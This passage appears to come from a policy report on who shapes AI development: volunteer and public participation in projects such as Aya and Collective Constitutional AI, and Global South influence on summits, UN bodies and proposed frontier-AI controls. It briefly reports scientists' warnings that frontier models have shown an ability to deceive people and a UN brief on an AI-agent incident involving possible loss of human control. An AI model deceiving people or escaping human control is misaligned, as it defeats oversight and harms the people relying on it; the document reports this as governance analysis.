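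Volunteers judged one another's work, so the lab's staff didn't have to make thousands of small decisions in languages they didn't speak. But the organisers wrote the formula and the guidelines. The guidelines urged people to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, because long answers help a model write naturally. Answers became markedly longer after the change. Speakers had a reason to write a paragraph even when they thought a one-word answer was more polite or more useful.

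### What stayed with Cohere's lab

Volunteers changed some of the organisers' plans. They disputed the lab's assumptions about which forms of speech were languages and which were dialects. *Sathakams* are a traditional form of poetry taught in schools, and the Telugu ambassador's group added as many as it could find to the data set. The lab had planned for 101 languages, using the list from an older Google model called mT5. Wolof, spoken mainly in Senegal, wasn't on the list, but the lab added it because its speakers contributed so much.

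The lab then left Wolof out of the model. Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Aya Model* that they built on mT5 because it covered more languages than any other open model, although it was old and weaker than newer models. Teaching a model a new language so late in training is difficult, so they used only data in mT5's 101 languages, which did not include Wolof. The decision was technically reasonable, but it meant that the Wolof speakers' work had no effect on the model.

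The lab also decided what share of the training the volunteers' writing would make up. It planned to train the model on 25 million examples, and the volunteers' examples came to only 0.7% of that. The rest came from existing data sets, machine translation and answers written by Command, Cohere's commercial model. The lab tested mixes in which the volunteers' work made up 10%, 20% or 25% of training. To reach 25%, it had to repeat each of the volunteers' examples about 31 times. Cohere's terms forbid people to train other models on Command's answers, but the company granted the project an exception, which the volunteers had no power to do.

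The finished model, Aya, had 13 billion parameters. It beat BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions, on most tasks, although BLOOMZ was more than 13 times larger. mT0x is a fairer comparison because the lab made it by training the same base model on older data in the same 101 languages. Aya scored 13.1% higher than mT0x on tasks that involve choosing an answer and 11.7% higher on tasks that involve writing one. Human judges preferred Aya's answers 75% of the time.

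Paid professionals made those judgements in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Russian, Serbian and Spanish. All of these languages have plenty of digital text, so a Malagasy speaker can learn very little from the 75%. The tests also can't separate the effect of the volunteers' work from that of the translated and machine-written data.

Cohere paid professional annotators 30 Canadian dollars an hour to correct translated test questions for the project, but it didn't pay the volunteers who wrote the training data. The volunteers received public credit, and the most active also got certificates and clothing. Many had their own reasons for joining. The Malagasy ambassador planned to use the data to build voice tools for people who cannot read, and didn't need Cohere's permission because the data and the model were released under the Apache 2.0 licence.

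Cohere did not need the volunteers' agreement to decide what came next. In May 2024 it released Aya 23, which covered 23 languages in greater depth, under a licence that prohibits commercial use. Malagasy, the language with the most contributions, was not among them. The lab had technical reasons to prefer fewer languages, since a model of fixed size performs worse when it has to learn too many, and the volunteers might have agreed with the choice.

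### Asking the public how a model should behave

Some companies have asked ordinary people to help write the rules for a model. The best-known experiment is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Anthropic normally trains its models with a "constitution", a list of principles. The model criticises its own answers and rewrites them to follow these principles. It then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and Anthropic uses these choices to train the model further.

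For the experiment, about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region, voted on short statements about how an AI should behave. They could also add their own statements. They wrote 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. The software, Polis, sorted people into groups with similar voting patterns and looked for statements that every group supported.

The method scored each statement by multiplying its levels of support in each group. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. One statement has the support of everyone in the first group and 45% of the second, while another has the support of 70% of each. The first statement is more popular overall, with 72.5% against 70%, but it scores 1 × 0.45 = 0.45, and the other scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The method favours agreement between groups over a large majority in one of them. It also tends to drop statements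 that a small group cares about and everyone else rejects.

The researchers removed duplicates, merged similar ideas and turned the remaining statements into training instructions. For example, a statement that an AI should be impartial would become an instruction to choose the more impartial of two answers. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on objectivity and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities.

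Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, people found them about equally helpful and harmless, and their political leanings were similar. The model trained on the constitution written by a thousand members of the public showed less social bias on a standard test, especially about disability and physical appearance.

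But the experiment didn't bind Anthropic, which chose the sample, moderated the statements and set how much agreement a statement needed. The company kept selling models trained on its own constitution, and later added one principle from the experiment to that constitution, about respect for disability rights. Everyone in the sample lived in the United States, though the company's models have users in most of the world.

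Later exercises reached more countries. In October 2023 Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. Participants read briefing material, talked in small groups, and answered the same questions before and after the process to show how it changed their minds. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank answers to difficult requests, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should act. OpenAI changed the document in some places where participants disagreed with it, and postponed or rejected other changes.

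The Collective Intelligence Project has also run Global Dialogues, repeated surveys of about 1,000 people spread across dozens of countries. A sample of 1,000 people from 60 countries would average about 17 per country, which is enough to find a complaint common to many places but far too few to tell what people in a country such as Peru want.

None of these exercises required a company to follow the result. A company could promise in advance, for instance, to adopt any rule that won 70% support in every participating country unless independent reviewers found it dangerous. It might then have to adopt rules it disliked, which may be why the exercises have ended in reports and selective changes.

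### Chinese and Western scientists on AI safety

The most prominent attempt at cooperation in safety research is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023. Its conveners included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from China. Meetings followed in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025.

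The conveners invite mostly senior scientists and governance experts, who agree on a public statement in English and Chinese. In Beijing, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross. For example, no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, and none should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. In Venice, they called for emergency plans and for international research into how to verify safety claims.

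The participants shared decisions about the wording of the statements, but about nothing beyond it. A text agreed by scientists in rival countries is useful to diplomats who need a starting point, but it does not bind governments or companies. Although some signatories advise their governments, it is hard to trace any policy to the meetings. The dialogues connect countries that already do frontier work, so they give scientists in Beijing and Montreal more of a say than anyone in Dhaka.

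### One Chinese word for safety and security

A statement in two languages can hide a disagreement. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. *Shipin anquan* is food safety, *guojia anquan* is national security, and *rengong zhineng anquan* can be either AI safety or AI security. English speakers in the field usually use "safety" for preventing accidents and harmful behaviour by the system, and "security" for protection against attackers, spies and thieves.

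The Chinese word *anquan* can mean both "safety" and "security". If a proposal said that "states should share safety research but protect security research", a literal Chinese translation would say that states should share their *anquan* research and protect their *anquan* research. The translator would have to add words, perhaps "preventing loss of control" for the first and "preventing theft and attack" for the second. Each addition narrows the meaning, and the two delegations may not have agreed on the narrower version.

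In February 2025, for example, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government wanted to signal a focus on crime and national security, and said that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Both names have the same ordinary translation in Chinese, so a reader of Chinese news could have missed the change in focus.

The ambiguity works in the other direction too. China's main guidance document on the subject, first published in 2024, is titled the AI Safety Governance Framework in English. It covers flaws in models, cyberattacks and the effect of AI on public opinion. An English reader who expects only the first may think the other two are off topic, although *anquan* covers all three.

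Nuclear experts have dealt with the same problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency's Chinese texts use *he anquan* for nuclear safety and *he anbao* for nuclear security, but the Chinese government used *anquan* in its name for the Nuclear Security Summits of the 2010s. Since separate words help only if everyone uses them, it would be safer in AI to name the specific danger each time, for example by writing "theft" in both languages when discussing stolen model weights. Spanish *seguridad* also covers both meanings, which may be part of the translation problem that Levy Daniel described.

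### Regional safety groups

Training groups have made it easier to work in AI safety without moving to London or San Francisco. The ILINA Program in Nairobi and AI Safety South Africa in Cape Town run courses and research fellowships, as do the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, WhiteBox Research in Manila and the Singapore AI Safety Hub. Students in Buenos Aires can discuss the subject in Spanish, but most of the reading is still in English. Much of the field's money comes from donors in the United States and Britain.

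These groups have more control over their research questions than labellers or survey respondents do. Cecil Abungu, who founded ILINA, was the lead author of the paper discussed earlier, which argues that Global South countries should prepare for highly capable AI before it exists, and no frontier company had to approve the question. A student in Manila can study the inner workings of an open-weight model without asking anyone, but she needs the developer's permission to do the same with a closed one. A funder abroad may also prefer a topic that is already popular in California.

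The Global South AI Safety Research Network, launched in 2026, could strengthen the groups' position if members agree on priorities and approach funders and companies together. A shared computing budget would help more, because members could then choose large experiments too. If the network mainly passes on fellowships and reading lists designed elsewhere, its members will gain skills and contacts but little new power.

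### Which degree each project reached

People in the same project can participate to different degrees, so the table gives the degree for most of the active participants and the main exception.

| Project | Who set the main goal | Who held the computing power | Degree for most active participants | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience | Hugging Face and two French public bodies | The French state | Sharing decisions | The founders fixed the goal and the schedule |
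| Aya | Cohere's research lab | The lab | Contributing labour or data | Ambassadors shared decisions about their own languages |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Anthropic | Being consulted | None |
| Meta's and OpenAI's exercises | The companies | The companies | Being consulted | None |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | The conveners | Not needed | Sharing decisions about a text | Being consulted, at most, on policy |
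| Regional safety groups | The groups, within what funders support | Mostly outsiders | Owning their own research | No say over frontier models |

BigScience came closest to sharing decisions about a large model. This was possible because it had public computing power and a rule that let three speakers add a language. Participants wrote the terms for using BLOOM, but they had no organisation through which they could own the model jointly, change those terms or decide on a successor.

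Aya is the hardest project to judge. Its ambassadors decided much about how to represent their languages, and the paper by Üstün and colleagues lists the lab's volunteer community as an affiliation for seven of its 17 authors. But most of the 2,997 participants wrote and rated examples under rules that the lab had made. Calling this participation-washing would be unfair, since the lab published the data and openly described the limits of the work. A modest change, giving the ambassadors a binding vote on the base model and on which languages a successor must keep, would have allowed a somewhat greater degree of participation. Speakers of Wolof and Malagasy could then have argued for keeping their languages before the lab dropped them.

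## Whether international bodies give excluded countries influence

When Cohere's lab left Wolof out of its Aya model, the Wolof speakers had nobody to appeal to. Governments have more places to complain. Since 2023 they have met at four AI summits, linked their AI safety institutes in a network, set up a scientific panel at the United Nations and signed several declarations about frontier AI. But a delegate can attend all of these meetings without changing anything, so it helps to apply four tests of influence:

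- **A seat.** The country can attend and speak.
- **A hand in the agenda.** It can get a problem discussed, or change what the others count as a safety problem.
- **The means to check claims.** It has the staff, the computers and the access to a model that it needs to find out whether a developer's statements are true.
- **Power over developers.** A developer acts differently because of what the country decided.

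The American order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, is the clearest example of power over a developer. A country can be able to check developers' claims without having that power. Britain's AI Security Institute can check more claims than almost any other public body, but it could not make Anthropic hand over Mythos 5.1.

### The summits

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government named Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria among the countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that frontier AI could cause serious harm through misuse or loss of control. Out-Law News reported that 28 countries, including China, and the European Union signed it. The next day a smaller group, made up of the EU and ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain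 and the United States), agreed with the leading companies that government agencies would test new models before and after release. Kenya and Brazil attended the summit, but the agreement gave them no part in the testing.

In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to link their safety institutes, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*. Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda signed only a broader ministerial statement. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the 27 countries that signed it. They agreed, among other things, that frontier AI might help terrorists and other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons.

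The Paris summit of February 2025 had a wider agenda, including jobs, energy use and public-interest AI. About 60 countries, among them China and India, signed its statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States, which has the most frontier developers, refused to sign, as did Britain.

India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in the Global South. More than 80 countries endorsed the declaration, this time including the United States and China. Leading American companies and several Indian ones also promised, in the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, to share aggregated data about how people use their systems and to strengthen testing across languages and local settings.

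The promise on languages is the best example of a Global South country influencing a summit's agenda. India chose the theme and the guests, and testing in many languages was not a headline commitment at Bletchley. But the promise is voluntary, so each company decides which languages to test and whether a bad result should delay a release. Two months after the summit, Anthropic published a language comparison for Claude Mythos Preview that covered seven languages. Hindi was the only one from India, and none came from sub-Saharan Africa.

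### The network of AI safety institutes

The institutes' network is smaller than the summits and does more technical work. When the network was founded in Seoul, the UK government said members would share information about models' limitations, capabilities and risks, and monitor particular harms and incidents. The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and a year later they replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science". Kenya joined although it had not signed the statement of intent.

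Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, has called his country the network's only member from the Global South. Singapore belongs to the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, but it is richer than most of Europe and runs some of the network's technical work. That left Kenya to represent most of Africa, Latin America and Asia.

Kenya's membership in the network had some effect. The network's joint test included Swahili, and Kenyan annotators found failures that an automatic grader had missed. But Singapore ran the models, and both were open-weight, so anyone could have downloaded them. Orembo points out that the institutes' access to closed models depends on voluntary arrangements with companies, so joining the network does not entitle Kenya to test the next Claude or GPT before release.

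Kenya's Communications Authority has also set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out new AI applications under its supervision. Orembo welcomes this but thinks Kenya still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems and contribute tests of its own.

### How the United Nations chose its scientists

Member countries can take part in United Nations decisions on AI without an invitation. In September 2024, all 193 members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy in which they promised to create a scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly founded the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution on 26 August 2025.

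The negotiations divided rich and poor countries, according to Tony Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Oweke had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in United Nations talks on AI. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and play a larger part in nominating its experts. Northern governments fiercely opposed anything that might let states influence the science. Both sides agreed to keep technology companies at a distance. They could not settle the details, so they adopted a vague resolution that left the panel's working methods undecided.

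The secretary-general's office received more than 2,600 applications, and Guterres proposed 40 people. Limits applied to how many could share a nationality or an employer. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members come from all five UN regions and serve in a personal capacity, so a Kenyan scientist on the panel can raise a problem in Kenya but does not speak for its government.

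The AI panel first met on 3 March and published its report on 1 July. Oweke notes that the comparable panel on climate change takes six to seven years over each cycle, and the one on biodiversity takes three. Those panels use the time to have governments and outside experts review the drafts, so the AI panel was faster partly because it did less checking.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, and that it may be too late to act by the time evidence of a danger is clear. The report covers seven subjects, including security, human rights, the economy and child safety, a much wider range than Bletchley's. In September the panel published a short brief about an incident involving AI agents. According to Outlook India, the brief treated a possible loss of human control as a matter of collective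 security.

The panel's task is to bring together existing research. It has no right to enter a laboratory or demand access to a model, so it depends on what developers and their testers publish.

### Doubts about the panel's independence

The main criticism came a week after the report appeared. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden (2026) argue that readers cannot tell how independent the panel is of companies or states. The panel named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from a technology fortune. It did not publish the amounts, the conditions or its members' own interests. By Oweke's count, four of the panel's 40 members worked mainly for big American technology companies.

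Tucker and colleagues also question what the panel wrote. The panel warned against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems, then used developers' test scores to support many of its claims about what AI can do. It emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk most without explaining how it ranked its subjects, and this ranking matches the research interests of some of its best-known members. It was supposed to document disagreement but presented a broad consensus, noting only that no member endorsed every point.

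They stress that none of this is evidence of capture. They want the panel to publish its methods, its members' interests and the competing views on disputed questions. They also want member states to pay into a common fund so that no donor can be linked to a particular finding. The European Medicines Agency already keeps a searchable database of its experts' interests, so the request is ordinary. Dignum disclosed that she also had a stake in the debate, having sat on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

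The United Nations has given only a general answer. Guterres introduced the panel as fully independent and its mandate as strictly scientific, which states the aim but does not address the complaints about disclosure. The panel has a better defence for using developers' evidence, because only developers have a full view of their own models. If it refused their figures, it would have little to report about the newest models. It could accept the figures and still mark which claims nobody outside the companies has checked.

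In September, Guterres invited outside experts, including staff at frontier laboratories and safety institutes, to take part in the panel's work, according to El Balad's *إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي المتقدمة*. Their knowledge would help, but involving them would make declarations of interest more urgent.

The critics in Umeå and the developing countries want partly opposite things. Removing all government influence from the panel would also remove Kenya's and Bolivia's. Those governments wanted the link because they expected that, without it, scientists from rich countries and companies would set the agenda. Letting every government suggest questions, while leaving the answers to the scientists, would satisfy much of both demands. The climate and biodiversity panels already work roughly this way.

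### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the panel's report. Any member state could attend. By Orembo's account, speakers in the safety session fell into three camps: scientists warned that frontier models had shown an ability to deceive people, a middle group of countries wanted common standards, and most Global South governments talked about power and capacity.

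A delegate from Pakistan observed that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. South Africa demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister said that when AI infrastructure is concentrated in a few places, the evidence about AI's risks is concentrated there too. A country without computing clusters can produce little research on how models fail its people, and without that research it struggles to get anyone to consider those failures.

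The Dialogue ended with a summary by its co-chairs and made no rules. The Pakistani complaint is on record, but the same countries and companies still write the standards. In July, a representative of Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said that the next divide would increasingly concern "access to the capacity to shape technology". Schoemaker (2026), who works for the United Nations' own university, quotes the remark in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*.

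The United Nations has begun to respond to the demand for AI capacity. More than twenty countries have nominated centres for a training network, and a three-billion-dollar Global Fund for AI has been proposed. McNeil (2026) objects in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that such a fund would probably rely on the dominant companies for money, computing power, models and training, so countries would get more AI but remain just as dependent. How countries spent the money would matter a great deal. Buying credits for an American cloud service would tie Malawi more closely to its supplier, but it could instead pay Malawian testers to help it judge the supplier's products.

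### China's offer

China founded the World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 members. Schoemaker classes it as a cooperation body that does not make rules. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports that its founding coincided with China's main AI conference, where Beijing courted the Global South with training, infrastructure and a bid for more influence over global governance.

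The offer suits governments that worry more about missing out on AI than about its dangers. At the conference, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" and that countries must first be able to seize the opportunities. Xue Lan, a Chinese expert on AI governance, called for compatible national rules and more cooperation between North and South.

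Members are represented in the organisation and probably have some influence over which training and equipment they receive. But China leads the organisation and is home to the developers, so a member that wanted Chinese companies to delay a dangerous model would have to persuade the Chinese government. Members can already check many Chinese models without any organisation's help, because companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights.

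### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a short joint statement. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) makes three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
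- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.
- Members of the United Nations should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross agreed capability thresholds.

Twenty-two leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission, signed the statement at its launch. Kenya and South Africa were the only African countries to sign, and no Latin American country did. By the next day, the Dutch government's version listed 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, but the statement remained open to others.

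The request for scientific capacity in every region matches what South Africa and other developing countries had asked for in Geneva, so their concerns had reached the agenda of some rich countries. But the text is not binding. Hindustan Times (2026) notes that it establishes no agency, thresholds or compulsory testing, all of which governments would still have to negotiate. The American and Chinese governments, which could impose testing on most frontier developers, were not among those asking for it.

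Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate, in Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That model has some promise for countries without frontier AI. The IAEA's board reserves seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology but fills most of the others by election, with places for every region, and its inspectors can find out things that most members could never learn alone. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept full inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open. An AI agency on the same pattern would inspect countries without frontier AI, such as Kenya, more thoroughly than the United States.

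Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, thought the Call was too slow. He said a worldwide agreement would take years while the companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argued that the European Union and the American government could already enforce existing law, including laws against hacking, and threaten executives with prison. This could work faster than a treaty, but it would leave the decisions to the EU and the United States.

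### What Washington and Beijing arranged in the same month

Senior officials from the United States and China, the two governments missing from the Call, met on 20 September and promised further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping that week, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". No other country takes part in the dialogue, which China calls the China–US AI Dialogue.

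On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Some 400 scientists had this weakness in mind two weeks later when they called voluntary commitments insufficient, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Foreign governments had no part in the accord and have no right under it to see the auditors' findings.

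These arrangements involve far fewer people than the Call and are much closer to the developers. The American government showed in June that it can stop a model in a day, and the Chinese government has similar authority over Chinese companies. If the two governments agreed on a limit, they could impose it, but so far they have only agreed to talk.

### Smaller clubs in November

France, which had not signed the Call for Control, produced its own declaration. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) came out of a meeting that President Macron hosted on 9 November, and it cites the Call for Control among the efforts it builds on. Six countries signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Unlike the Call for Control, it also has corporate signatories. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft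 and Mistral, but not Google or Meta. The American treasury secretary took part in the talks, but the United States did not sign.

The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of serious incidents and shut systems down when they go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Signatories also plan a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, so people can compare models. This would help a regulator in Accra more than most of the other promises, because the regulator could read the assessments without joining anything. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, liked the contents but said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that such promises fail without regulators to follow up on them.

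Five of the six countries had also signed the Call for Control. When the discussion moved from general requests to promises by companies, the Call's two African signatories, Kenya and South Africa, were missing from the Paris list.

A third club, Pax Silica, is an American initiative to secure the materials, energy and infrastructure that AI needs. The United States and nine partners signed a declaration under it on 15 November. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) lists the partners as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. In September, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, had urged the Global South to use its own platforms so that richer countries would not push its concerns aside. India can do that and still join an American club because it has engineers, a huge market and a growing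 chip industry to offer, while Malawi has much less to bargain with.

### How the bodies compare

The table applies the four tests to countries of the Global South as things stood in December 2026.

| Body | Seat | Hand in the agenda | Means to check claims | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Many, by the host's invitation | Strong for India as host, weak for most guests | None | Voluntary promises |
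| Network of AI safety institutes | Kenya | Some, such as the choice of Swahili | Open-weight models; closed ones only if a company agrees | None |
| UN scientific panel | Scientists from every region, no governments | Through individual members | Published evidence only | None |
| Global Dialogue | Every UN member | Can raise any subject, cannot decide | None | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | 29 members, led by China | Probably some, over training and equipment | Depends on the training | None |
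| Call for Control | Open to all | Regional testing capacity is among its demands | Requested, not yet provided | None |
| US–China dialogue | None | None | None | None for others, potentially great for the two governments |
| White House accord | None | None | None | None |
| Paris Call | Open to all, Bahrain at launch | Little so far | Public risk assessments, if companies supply them | Voluntary promises |
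| Pax Silica | A few, including India | Supply chains and AI adoption | None | Indirect, through supplies |

Excluded countries have gained many seats on international bodies since 2023, and a fair amount of influence over what people discuss. Very few of them can check a developer's claims, and no international body lets them stop a release. The arrangement between the United States and China, which is the most likely to restrain developers, gives other countries no seat.

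The table records formal rights and known results, so it may miss informal or unreported influence. For example, a company might test more languages after an Indian minister asks an embarrassing question, but never mention the connection. Most of these bodies were also less than a year old, so it would be unfair to expect much from them.

### Why negotiate in a small group

The best reason to leave most countries out is that they do not build frontier AI. American and Chinese institutions produced nearly nine in ten of the notable models of 2025, so a limit that both governments enforced would cover most of the danger. Two delegations can also move faster than 193 countries' delegations, and can share secrets that neither would reveal to a full assembly. Each government mainly fears that the other will race ahead, and a promise from a third country, such as Uruguay, would not ease that fear.

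Nuclear history offers some support. In July 1963, American, Soviet and British negotiators met in Moscow and agreed in less than two weeks on a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They opened it to all countries, and more than a hundred signed within months. People around the world breathed in less fallout as a result, although hardly any of their governments had helped write the treaty.

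An agreement's speed and strength seem to depend more on what the parties are willing to accept than on how many there are. The White House accord had only seven parties but produced nothing that a court could enforce. The General Assembly, with 193 members, went from a resolution to a published scientific report in ten months.

### Why include everyone

Supporters of universal talks argue first that countries should consent to decisions about AI that affect them. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading technology companies asked the American government, which was best placed to act, to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing frontier AI, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Rwanda's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, thought the instinct was right but objected in New York in September that the rest of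 the world had not agreed to a speed chosen by a few firms and governments, KT Press reported. He described companies discussing standards in one room and rival governments negotiating in another, while the countries that will depend on the systems wait outside both.

Talks that include every country may also improve compliance, because countries that had no part in an agreement can undermine it. When governments agreed in 1987 to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, China and India stayed out. Both planned to make many refrigerators, so their refusal could have ruined the agreement. They joined after rich countries agreed in 1990 to help pay for substitutes. Today a country with cheap energy and large data centres could host developers seeking to avoid American or Chinese limits, which would give it similar bargaining power. Negotiators could safely ignore a country with neither,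 so the compliance argument gives them little reason to include the poorest countries.

Those countries have to rely on the third argument, about harm to people outside the agreement. The United States and China might promise not to use AI agents against each other's banks without extending that promise to other countries' banks. Even if they report incidents to each other honestly, other governments can remain uninformed. The Australian government learned of the Medicare incident three months late, and a channel between the United States and China would not have informed it any sooner. The 400 scientists from 34 countries who wrote in October proposed an international body that would keep a register of significant incidents and eventually make it public, which would be more useful to third countries. A few days earlier, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that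 the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems. That may be true in Europe, but the Act does not protect people in countries outside the EU, such as Nigeria.

The test ban also illustrates this argument. France and China refused to join, and France kept testing bombs in the atmosphere over Polynesia. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand, which were worried about fallout but had no seat in any nuclear negotiation with France, took it to the International Court of Justice. France announced an end to its atmospheric tests before the court gave its judgment. The case was probably only one of several pressures on France, but countries could bring it without having nuclear weapons to bargain with.

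Universal bodies often agree only on vague texts, such as the resolution that created the scientific panel, and governments have made the climate panel's reports steadily harder to approve. Schoemaker accepts that clubs are legitimate but notes that each chooses its own members. States with something to trade can get in, but the rest are in "queues" and may have to accept others' terms for computing power and standards to join.

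The choice can differ by subject. Sharing incident reports with every country takes little effort and seldom requires the United States and China to trust each other. Limiting the training of dangerous models does require that trust, so the two countries might agree on a limit first and then open the agreement to others, as the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did with the 1963 test ban treaty. The danger is that the countries that negotiate first keep control. Each of the three original parties to the test ban treaty can veto any amendment.

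Britain will lead the G20 in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the presidency to broker a global AI agreement, according to Stanciuc. The group includes the United States and China, as well as Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa and the African Union. But membership may not secure a country's participation. In November 2025 President Trump announced that South Africa would not be invited to the 2026 summit, which the United States was hosting.

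The United Nations will review the Global Digital Compact in the same year, under a new secretary-general. Schoemaker hopes the review will examine the clubs as well as the Compact's text. He also suggests peer review, in which governments publicly question one another about their conduct. They already do this for human rights, and the practice has changed some states' behaviour even though it is not binding. Peer review on AI would let Ghana ask the American government how it had tested a model that Ghanaians use.

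### "Inclusion without capacity is ceremonial"

Ghana could ask a more precise question if it had tested the model too. Nsengiyumva made this point in New York, saying that "inclusion without capacity is ceremonial" because most states cannot yet assess a frontier model.

The claim is too strong if taken literally. Costa Rica's minister did not need a laboratory to explain why evidence is concentrated where the computers are. India got multilingual testing into the companies' commitments by hosting a summit, and Rwanda and Germany have equal votes in the General Assembly.

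The claim is right about checking developers' safety claims. A Rwandan official who hears that a medical chatbot is safe can ask for evidence, but somebody has to test the chatbot in Kinyarwanda before the official can contradict the developer. Without such tests, even a country that belonged to every body in the table would have to trust the companies or a testing institute in London. Orembo likewise writes that Africa needs institutions that can produce safety evidence from African settings, as well as seats in existing bodies.

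The reverse is also true, and Nsengiyumva left it out. Capacity without access achieves little, as the British institute found with Mythos 5.1.

### A testing centre for a region

Nsengiyumva proposed a shared African testing centre hosted by Rwanda's National AI Agency. Orembo prefers an institute under the African Union, which could draw on the Union's existing data policy and AI strategy. Both suggest a shared body because Africa's 54 countries differ greatly in staff, equipment and money, and few could support a full institute of their own.

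Sharing a centre would make the cost manageable. The British institute's budget is about 80 million dollars a year. Split equally among 54 countries, that would be about 1.5 million each, and a centre with a quarter of the British budget would cost each country less than 400,000. Finding and keeping specialists would be harder, because companies abroad can pay them far more.

The choice of host matters because governments would have to trust the centre with reports of failures in their hospitals, tax offices and perhaps security services. The Democratic Republic of Congo accuses Rwanda of backing rebels on Congolese territory, and United Nations experts have supported the accusation. The Congolese government would be very unlikely to send such reports to a Rwandan government agency. An African Union institute would be easier to trust, though slower to set up, and Rwanda could still provide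 the building and some of the staff.

A centre could do useful work before any company agreed to cooperate. It could download and test open-weight models, which are cheap enough to be popular in Africa and have some of the weakest safeguards in languages other than English, and it could test closed models through the paid interfaces that customers use. It would start with languages such as Swahili, Hausa, Amharic and Yoruba, in which translation and grading already work reasonably well. It would need the developer's consent for deeper testing, such as examining a model before release or with its safeguards switched off.

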